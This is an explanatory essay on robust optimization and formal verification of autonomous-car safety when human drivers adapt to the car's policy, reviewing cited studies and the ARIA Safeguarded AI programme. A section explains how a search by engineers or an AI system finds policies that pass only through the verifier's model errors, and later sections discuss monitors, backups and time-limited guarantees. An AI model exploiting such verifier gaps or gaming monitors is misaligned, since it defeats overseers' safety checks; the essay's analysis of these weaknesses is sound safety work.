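In *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report how large a problem these methods can solve within two hours on a single processor core. On road networks with 275 junctions, the standard method solved one problem out of ten. If the uncertain quantities are yes-or-no, such as whether a road is blocked, the standard dual is unavailable. For these problems, they tested networks with at most 20 junctions.

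For these harder cases, Lefebvre and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a leader chooses x and a follower then chooses the worst u in U(x). Their method was faster than the existing software they compared it with. An individual driver's choice to cut in or stay put is also yes-or-no, so a model of individual drivers would be one of these harder cases. A model of the share of drivers who cut in could use a continuous set.

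### Taking the decision out of the set

Sometimes a change of variable removes the dependence. Zhang and Feng give the simplest case, a quantity u that lies between 0 and x. Any such quantity can be written as

u = x × w, with w between 0 and 1

The set of values w can take does not depend on x. In the car example, u = 0.3xw, and the condition becomes 0.3x²w ≤ 0.15 for every w between 0 and 1. The worst case is w = 1, which again limits x to 70.7%.

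This is the equivalent, in optimization, of looking for an invariant parameter. The policy changes the rate of cutting in but not w, just as choices in a structural model change while preferences stay fixed. All the dependence on x is now in a formula that others can inspect.

In *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets*, Zhang, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015) extend the method to any set made by stretching, rotating or shifting a fixed *primitive* set. They prove that the problem can be rewritten in terms of the fixed set without changing its optimal value. In their setting, the standard dual of the original problem is nonconvex, but rewriting the problem first produces a convex one. They also restrict how the controller may respond to disturbances, which makes the solution approximate. For a problem about reserve capacity on a power grid, the method took less than 0.3 seconds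 and came within 0.71% of the optimum.

The substitution doesn't always remove the products. They remain in the car example because x affects both how many drivers try to cut in and how often the car brakes for those who do.

Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026), in *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization*, apply the change of variable to a model of Great Britain's grid with 29 nodes. A day ahead, the grid operator decides how much wind power to leave out of the schedule. Suppose that the wind at one node could produce anything from 100 megawatts less than forecast to 80 more. If the operator schedules 30 megawatts less than the forecast, the imbalance to be corrected on the day lies between −70 and +110. The operator's decision has moved the set, and the imbalance can be written as

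−70w + 110(1 − w), with w between 0 and 1

Van Caelenberg and colleagues estimated ranges for forecast errors from 2022 data and tested them on 2023 data. The ranges were meant to contain 95% of outcomes but contained 93.7% on average, and between 90.5% and 97.3% at individual nodes. An older approximate method led to energy and reserve costs up to 17% higher in some hours, although its average energy cost was only about 1% higher. Both methods used uncertainty sets that depend on the decision, so the comparison shows the benefit of solving the problem more exactly, not the benefit of modelling that dependence.

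The method works well here because the wind doesn't respond to the schedule, so the forecast error doesn't depend on the operator's decision. That decision shifts the imbalance by simple arithmetic. When the uncertain quantity is drivers' behaviour, no comparable physical fact guarantees that w stays between 0 and 1. If drivers learn to exploit the car in a new way, the 0.3 in the formula could rise.

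### When the probabilities are uncertain too

*Distributionally robust optimization* lies between the stochastic and robust approaches. The planner doesn't know the distribution but can limit it to an *ambiguity set* 𝒫(x), and guards against the worst distribution in that set:

choose x to minimise the largest average of c(x, u) over all distributions P in 𝒫(x)

Suppose engineers know only the average number of cut-ins per trip and want to limit the share of trips with five or more. If the average is 1, that share is at most 20%, which occurs when 20% of trips have exactly five cut-ins and the rest have none. If giving way more often raises the average to 2, the maximum share rises to 40%. Engineers who kept using the old average would still calculate a maximum of 20%, half the correct figure.

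Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. One of their problems concerns a shop that sets prices and orders stock before it knows demand. The average demand for each product must lie close to

usual average × (1 + a₁ × price 1 + a₂ × price 2 + …)

where the coefficient on the product's own price is negative. For example, suppose that the usual average is 100, the coefficient is −0.02 and the product costs £10, with no effect from other prices. The formula gives 80, and a tolerance of 10% allows any average from 72 to 88. A similar condition limits the spread of demand. Their other problem is where to put service centres when customers are more likely to use a nearby one.

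A plan chosen because it looks best usually turns out worse than it looked. In the stocking problem, the decision-dependent ambiguity set reduced this disappointment by up to 65% compared with one that ignores the decision. On new data, its plans performed up to 11% better on average in the stocking problem and up to 7% better in the location problem. Solving took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large stocking problems and 2 to 12 times as long for location problems.

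An earlier study, *Distributionally Robust Facility Location Problem under Decision-dependent Stochastic Demand* (2019), likewise found that its method led to higher profits and less unmet demand than existing methods.

These gains are for planners who have a formula for how customers respond. Rahimian and Mehrotra base its form on choice models like McFadden's, but in their experiments they set the coefficients according to how similar the products are or how far away the centres are. The results are evidence that using a known response helps, but they don't show how well anyone could estimate one.

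Their method also uses the same finite list of possible outcomes for every decision, and the decision affects only the probabilities. An outcome missing from the list therefore has zero probability whatever the decision. This may be harmless when planning stock levels, but a safety engineer would have to list dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

Some responses are easier to describe as a change in the mix of people. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Multimodal Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2024), the population has several modes, and the decision changes the probability of each. For example, a new policy might raise the share of pushy drivers from 10% to 20%, which lowers the share of other drivers from 90% to 80%. The planner can then allow for uncertainty about how each group behaves.

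### Learning the dependence from past decisions

Instead of assuming a formula, a planner can estimate one. Sun and Yu (2026), in *Contextual Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty via Nonparametric Learning*, assume that

outcome = Q(decision, circumstances) + error

where Q is an unknown function and the error averages zero. They fit Q to records of past decisions, using nearest neighbours, decision trees or neural networks, and keep the errors that the fitted function made on those records. To evaluate a new decision, they take the function's prediction and add each of the past errors in turn, which gives a range of scenarios. In tests on pricing and on the location of facilities, this consistently did better than a method that assumed a particular form for Q.

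The method adds the same errors whatever the decision, so it assumes that decisions don't affect them. It also needs past decisions that varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a shop raised its prices in weeks when it expected more customers, its records could be misleading.

Sun and Yu prove that, under certain conditions, their solutions approach the true optimum as data accumulate. But the data must cover decisions like the one being considered. In the earlier example of three roads, the structural model predicted that 88% of drivers with a mild need would cut in on a car that always gives way. A single-nearest-neighbour model would use the closest road, where people gave way 60% of the time, and predict 40%. Averaging over more neighbours would lower the prediction further, and a decision tree also can't predict a value outside the range of its training data. A neural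 network like Sun and Yu's can extend the trend, but the data don't show whether it continues.

Other recent work improves the uncertainty set but still treats outcomes as independent of the decision. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits the shape of the set to the planner's objective, then uses separate data to restore the coverage guarantee. If those data describe drivers under π₀, the guarantee holds only under π₀.

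### Where a set of human behaviours would come from

For the car, U(x) has to contain what drivers might do once they know policy x. Nohadani and Sharma suggest using data or the context of the application to estimate how a decision affects the set, and they describe the values in their experiments as illustrative. For a road, that context includes engineering knowledge of how much strengthening reduces the damage, but for drivers it would have to include some account of why they behave as they do.

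A structural model is one way to get a range of behaviour for each policy. The earlier set Φ, for example, contains payoffs that all fit the data from a single road. Under these payoffs, 27% of drivers with a mild need cut in if the car gives way half the time, and between 62% and 99% do if it always gives way.

Φ corresponds to the primitive set. It stays fixed, while the set of behaviours moves and widens as the policy departs from the baseline. But this holds only for policies that don't change drivers' preferences.

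A limit on sensitivity would need less theory. Suppose 10% of drivers cut in when the car gives way half the time, and each ten-point rise in how often it gives way changes the share who cut in by at most four points. If the car always gives way, between 0 and 30% of drivers will cut in. As with ε, though, experiments provide only lower bounds on such a limit.

Optimization makes any error in the set more serious, because the best decision often lies at the edge of what the set permits. In the car example, the engineers chose x = 70.7% because the worst case there is exactly 15%. Even a slight underestimate of the coefficient would put the worst case over the limit, and if the true coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the worst case is 20%. If the engineers had used 0.4 as a precaution, they would have chosen x = 61%.

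A worst case also leaves out information that could help the engineers notice such an error. Bomze and Gabl describe a traveller who can reduce the uncertainty on some roads and ends up with three options, for which the journey costs between 3 and 4, between 2 and 4, and between 1 and 4. Robust optimization treats them as equally good because the worst case is always 4. Bomze and Gabl propose letting the planner state a further preference, such as for the most predictable option or the one with the best possible outcome. For a safety guarantee, there is a case for the most predictable option, because a narrow range is easier to refute. A journey that cost 2.5 would show that the first range was wrong but would be consistent with the other two.

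## Representing adaptation in a model that can be verified

A verifier can allow for adaptation only if the world model represents it. Engineers could represent it as a set of behaviours that varies with the policy or as a limit on how much behaviour can change, or they could model people as agents who pursue their own goals. They could also leave adaptation out of the model and restrict the guarantee to conditions in which it should stay small. Each of these four approaches replaces the premise that people will keep behaving as they did under π₀ with a different one.

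### Checking every behaviour in a set

Dalrymple and colleagues favour a nondeterministic model of people, a set H of possible behaviours without probabilities. Each behaviour may itself involve chance. The verifier has to prove that

ψ(π, M with h) lies in the permissible range for every h in H

The guarantee then holds on the road as long as b(π) is in H. The proof by Strauss and Mitsch treats the leading driver this way.

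If engineers build H from baseline data, it may not contain b(π). In the earlier example, the requirement is that at most 5% of ten-encounter trips end in an emergency stop. With drivers used to the baseline, a car that gives way has to stop in 0.4% of encounters, and careful engineers might let H contain every rate from 0.3% to 0.5%. At the worst rate in H, 0.5%, 4.9% of trips end in a stop, so a policy of always giving way passes. Once drivers have adapted, the rate is 1.2%, which is outside H, and 11.4% of trips end in a stop.

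The remedy is to replace H with H(π), a set that depends on the policy under test, just as U(x) depended on the decision. If H(π) for a car that always gives way runs from 0.3% to 1.5%, the worst case is 14.0% and the verifier rejects the policy. The set also covers the months when only some drivers have adapted, because it includes every rate between those two.

Engineers can already check sets of this kind. An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the verifier checks the model against the worst case within those ranges. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends standard verification techniques to these models and derives guarantees for intervals learned from samples. Those guarantees cover only sampling error. If the samples come from π₀, collecting more of them narrows the intervals around b(π₀),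 which makes them less likely to contain b(π).

If drivers never use some trick in 3,000 encounters, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to about 0.1%. The same paper shows that verification becomes harder when an interval includes zero, because the trick may or may not be possible. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) excludes such intervals, so a transition must either be impossible or have a lower limit above zero. Engineers using this method could give the trick a tiny positive lower limit, which should hardly affect the result for a short trip. If they left the trick out, they would be assuming that drivers never learn it.

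A set of possible human behaviours that is wide enough to be safe may be too wide to be useful. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. It is reasonable to require the lift to reach every requested floor eventually, even if a child keeps pressing button 1. But if the car had to be safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, the best policy would be to keep it locked in a garage.

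### A limit on how far behaviour can move

Engineers who can't list the possible behaviours may still be able to bound how much behaviour changes. The *total variation* distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. If drivers cut in during 10% of encounters under one policy and 12% under another, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.02.

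Let d(π, π₀) be the largest total variation distance, in any situation, between the actions the two policies choose. For a car that gives way 60% of the time instead of 50%, d is 0.1. Suppose that in every situation people's behaviour under π is within ε × d(π, π₀) of their behaviour under the baseline. Write F(π, b) for the probability that the car violates its specification within n steps when it follows π and people behave as b. Then

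F(π, b(π)) ≤ F(π, b(π₀)) + n × ε × d(π, π₀)

This follows from comparing two copies of the same trip. The car follows π in both, but the drivers in one copy behave as they did under the baseline, while those in the other have adapted. As long as the copies are in the same state, the drivers' choices can be generated from shared random numbers so that they differ with probability at most εd at each step. The copies therefore diverge within n steps with probability at most nεd. If they don't diverge, either both trips fail or neither does.

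For example, suppose that a trip has ten encounters, that the verifier finds a failure probability of 0.001 with baseline drivers, and that ε is 0.02. For the car that gives way 60% of the time, the bound is

0.001 + 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.021

The allowance for adaptation makes up 95% of this figure. If the specification allows failure on 5% of trips, and the first term stays at 0.001, the car may give way in up to about 74% of encounters. On longer trips the bound soon becomes useless. For the 60% policy, it reaches 1 after 500 encounters, and any probability satisfies a bound of 1.

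Total variation suits safety better than the Wasserstein distance used in performative prediction. In an example where two more drivers in every 100,000 cut in dangerously, the total variation distance is two in 100,000, which equals the increase in the probability of a dangerous cut-in, while the Wasserstein distance is only a tenth of a millimetre.

But total variation also counts harmless changes. In the example with invented payoffs, cut-ins jumped from 10% to 30% of encounters once the car gave way more than two-thirds of the time. Because this ε compares policies only with the baseline, it can be finite even when behaviour jumps suddenly, and here it is 1.2. For the 60% policy, the allowance for ten encounters would also be 1.2, although drivers facing that policy had not changed their behaviour.

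Most of those extra cut-ins would leave plenty of room. The derivation requires only that the two copies be in the same state of the model, so engineers can choose a coarser model that ignores harmless differences. The emergency-stop example has two states, driving and stopped, and adaptation raises the chance of a stop by 0.8 percentage points per encounter. The bound for ten encounters is 3.9% + 8% = 11.9%, close to the true 11.4%.

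It is difficult to collect enough evidence about very rare harms. To keep the allowance for ten encounters below one in a million, εd must be below one in ten million. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous behaviour is that rare, engineers would need to observe about 30 million encounters without a single case.

The formula (1 − δ)ⁿ, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, leads to almost the same number if δ, the model's chance of error at each step, equals εd. With δ = 0.002, the chance of an error within ten steps is 1.98%, compared with 2% from the bound. But they treat δ as a property of the world model, whereas εd also depends on the policy. This matters as soon as engineers compare policies:

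| Car gives way | Failure with baseline drivers | Adding δ = 0.002 per encounter | Adding εd per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Always | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |

The engineers would choose the car that always gives way if δ were constant, and the other car if the allowance grew with distance from the baseline.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

Engineers, or an AI system working for them, will usually propose policies until one passes verification. A policy can pass because it is safe or because the model misses what makes it dangerous, and the search can't distinguish the two. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidate policies are safe once people have adapted. The verifier passes all ten and, because of errors in its behavioural model, 2% of the other 990. It classifies 98% of the candidates correctly, but two-thirds of the roughly 30 policies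 that pass are unsafe.

Adaptation adds systematic errors. A model fitted under π₀ leaves out whatever drivers will later learn to exploit, so a policy that works only if they don't learn it looks better than it is. For example, a car that makes room when another driver indicates scores well against drivers who have not yet learned to exploit this.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law as a problem for specifications. They want ones that a system can satisfy completely, which would relieve the pressure to optimise further. This helps if engineers would otherwise keep optimising for a higher score, but it doesn't remove the selection in the example, where even the first policy to pass is unsafe with probability two-thirds.

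Starting with better candidates would help. Engineers could, for example, search only near policies that have worked on the road. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were safe, only 15% of those that passed would be unsafe. Engineers could also keep a second behavioural model in reserve and apply it only to policies that have already passed. If its errors were as rare as the first model's and independent of them, the unsafe share in the original example would fall from two-thirds to about 4%. Two models fitted to the same baseline data would not make independent errors about adaptation, so the reserve model should draw on different evidence, such as an earlier change of policy.

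### People with goals of their own

If people adapt to pursue goals, the model can include those goals and the verifier can compute how people will respond. *Rational verification* checks whether a property holds when agents pursue their own goals. This usually means checking *Nash equilibria*, in which no agent could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), by Julian Gutierrez, Michael Wooldridge and co-authors, presents EVE, a tool that can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every one.

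An automated car's policy is fixed once the company deploys it, and only other people adapt. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies this case, and its agents can include human users. The verifier fixes π, finds every equilibrium the others could reach in response, and checks whether the specification holds in each. This is the pre-policy question from causal games. The proof assumes that the payoffs in the model are people's real payoffs and that people respond to them rationally. Engineers would have to estimate those payoffs, as in a structural model.

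The computation can be very slow because EVE's running time grows polynomially with the number of states, exponentially with the number of agents and doubly exponentially with the length of their goals, which users write as formulas about events over time. A goal of length 3 can multiply the number of states by 2⁸, or 256, and a goal of length 5 by 2³², or about four billion. Simpler goals can make the problem easier. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that if agents care only about their average payoff, and the specification has a restricted form, finding an equilibrium that satisfies it reduces to a linear program. For some other goals, such as never running out of a resource, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether an equilibrium that satisfies the specification exists.

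A policy can also pass because the game has no equilibrium, which makes any statement about all of its equilibria true. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* gives an example in which the system always receives 0 but passes a test that requires more than 1. The proposed repair is to check the nearest thing to an equilibrium, where each agent could gain only a little by changing its rule. In the example, some agent can always gain at least 1. Once the verifier allows gains of that size, the system passes only if the requirement is below 0.

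Drivers' behaviour also involves chance, which the tool PRISM-games can represent. He and Parker extended it to games in which the transition probabilities are known only to within a range. When one player simply opposes the other, their method solved models with over two million states within two hours on a laptop-class processor, and took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities. When the players have separate goals, the largest model they solved had about 0.4 million states, and the ranges slowed some calculations enormously:

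| Model with separate goals | States | Time with exact probabilities | Time with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots crossing a grid | 20,450 | 9 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Users sharing a wireless channel | 33,886 | 19 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Users sending packets under a deadline | 413,035 | 4 seconds | 55 minutes |

A model of a single motorway encounter would be just small enough to verify. With 50 possible gaps, 20 speeds for each of two vehicles and 20 levels of the driver's belief about how often the car gives way, it has 400,000 states. Adding another vehicle would make it far too large. The method also allows only two players, so engineers would have to treat all the other drivers as a single player, though real drivers don't coordinate.

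### Several equilibria and imperfect people

Many games have more than one equilibrium. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at a junction, each of which can proceed or yield. In one equilibrium, car 2 yields and the others proceed, with payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. In another, car 2 proceeds and the others yield, with payoffs of −5, 5 and −5. PRISM-games can select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is the first one in this example, or the one that treats the players most equally.

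A driver's choice can depend on the payoff for an outcome that never occurs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make the driver of car 2 reckless by raising that driver's payoff from −1000 to −4.5 for the outcome in which all three cars proceed and crash. Yielding is then no longer the driver's best reply, and the selected equilibrium switches to the one in which car 2 proceeds. The three cars do not all proceed in either equilibrium, so watching the junction beforehand would not have revealed this payoff.

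A safety guarantee should therefore hold in every equilibrium. Suppose the automated car in the earlier example gives way exactly two-thirds of the time. Drivers with a mild need to change lanes are then indifferent between cutting in and staying put. If they all stay put, the car brakes in 6.7% of encounters, which meets the 15% limit, but if they all cut in, it brakes in 20%. A tool that selected the equilibrium with the least braking would approve the policy.

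When He and Parker allow for uncertain probabilities, they look for rules that remain an equilibrium whatever the true probabilities are. If no such rules exist, their algorithm stops without an answer. For a safety case, this is better than a pass given only because there was nothing to check, but the engineers still have no guarantee.

Real people don't always choose the best option. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes several alternatives. In a *quantal response*, people choose worse options less often, as in McFadden's logit formula. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, they differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Or the modeller can allow any choice whose payoff is close to the best. For the car, with the same payoffs as before, the braking rates are:

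| Car gives way | Drivers choose the best option | Logit choices | Worst case if drivers may fall 0.5 short of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 10.1% | 18.0% |
| 70% | 21.0% | 14.4% | 21.0% |

If drivers follow the logit formula, assuming perfect rationality is too optimistic at 60% and too pessimistic at 70%. Allowing for near-best choices is the most cautious of the three assumptions in two rows, but not at 50%, because logit drivers occasionally make mistakes that leave them more than 0.5 worse off. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) defines quantal response broadly enough to include any rule that makes better options more likely to be chosen, so a verifier could check a family of such rules instead of just one.

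All of these methods describe people who have finished adapting. A policy that is safe in equilibrium may be dangerous in the months before drivers understand it, for example when a car that has always given way starts to hold its speed. The verifier would have to check that period separately.

### A guarantee that expires

Engineers can also leave b̂ as it is and limit what they claim. The guarantee then covers only policies within a stated distance of one they have tested, for a stated time, and only while a monitor finds people behaving as the model predicts. The verifier's proof doesn't change, but the guarantee now also assumes that people's behaviour can't come to differ much from the model's predictions before the guarantee lapses.

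Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Suppose the engineers know that adaptation can raise the rate of emergency stops by at most 0.08 percentage points a month. The rate at launch is 0.40% per encounter, so after a month it will be at most 0.48%, which means emergency stops on at most 4.7% of trips, and the verifier approves one month. At the end of that month, the engineers measure 0.48%. Another month could raise the rate to 0.56%, or stops on 5.5% of trips, so the verifier refuses to renew. In the earlier example, the true figure after two months was 5.4%.

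This works only if people adapt no faster than the model's limit allows. A popular video about how to exploit the car could lead people to exceed that limit within a day.

A monitor could catch a sudden change if it tracks a common behaviour. Engineers need about 2,600 encounters to detect a rise in cut-ins from 10% to 12% of encounters, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise. At the same error rates, they need about half a million cut-ins, of which about 16 would be dangerous, to detect a rise in dangerous cut-ins from one to three in 100,000. But a change in common behaviour warns of a change in rare behaviour only if the two change together, which is itself an assumption about drivers.

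Dalrymple and colleagues want an automated car's backup, which takes over after an alarm, to have fewer safety rules and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. But the backup is part of the policy that people respond to. If cutting in sharply switches the car to a very cautious mode that lets everyone through, some drivers will learn to trigger it. The verifier should therefore treat the main controller, monitor and backup as a single policy.

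Staged deployment keeps each change small. With the figures from the sensitivity bound, the bound for a move from giving way half the time to always giving way is 0.001 + 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.101, which exceeds the 5% limit. If the move is made in five steps of ten points, each step adds 0.02 to the failure rate computed with the latest data. But the engineers have to wait for drivers to adapt before using those data as a new baseline. If a tenth of the remaining drivers adapt each month, 90% of them will have adapted after 22 months, so the four waits between the five stages take more than seven years.

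Small steps don't remove the need for ε either. For example, data from the 60% stage contain no sign of the jump in cut-ins at two-thirds.

### What current verification projects do about people

Recent projects have improved the treatment of uncertainty more than that of adaptation. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks what agents can achieve when probabilities learned from experience may be wrong. In some of its models, the probabilities are formulas with a few unknown parameters. One parameter could in principle be how often the car gives way. Human behaviour in the model would then depend on the car's policy, but someone would have to supply the formula.

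*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) fits a Markov chain to data from a user study to describe how people change the level of autonomy they want from a car as a scenario develops. The next state in a Markov chain depends only on the present one, but the chain could still represent learning if its states recorded what users had come to expect. The researchers leave open the possibility of using more complex models later.

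The largest of these efforts is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA that Dalrymple designed. Its budget is £59 million, according to the programme's web page (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In November, ARIA (2025) explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so the programme would focus on verification tools instead of training specialised systems to use them. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, makes cybersecurity the first area of application.

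Cybersecurity mostly doesn't need a behavioural model. If a proof shows that nobody can log in without the right credentials, whatever they type, then H contains every possible input, and attackers can't adapt by finding one outside it. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. Such a proof still depends on the hardware working as modelled and on nobody giving away a password.

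The programme's later targets, which include transport routing, clinical trials, energy networks, and models of epidemics and the economy, depend much more on how people behave. Ammann plans for models that can combine probabilities with nondeterminism, and for systems that have a monitor and a backup alongside the main controller. Six teams from economics, law, the social sciences and other fields are working on how specifications can reflect society's values. That work concerns what people want from a system, and the thesis doesn't discuss how people's behaviour might change once the system is in use.

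Adaptation is especially important to one proposal in the thesis, where Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Baseline data can describe how people behave if nothing changes, but the risk with the system in use depends on b(π). An error in predicting adaptation therefore affects only one side of the comparison and doesn't cancel out. If the true risk is 3.9% without the system and 11.4% with it, a model that ignores adaptation could show no difference.
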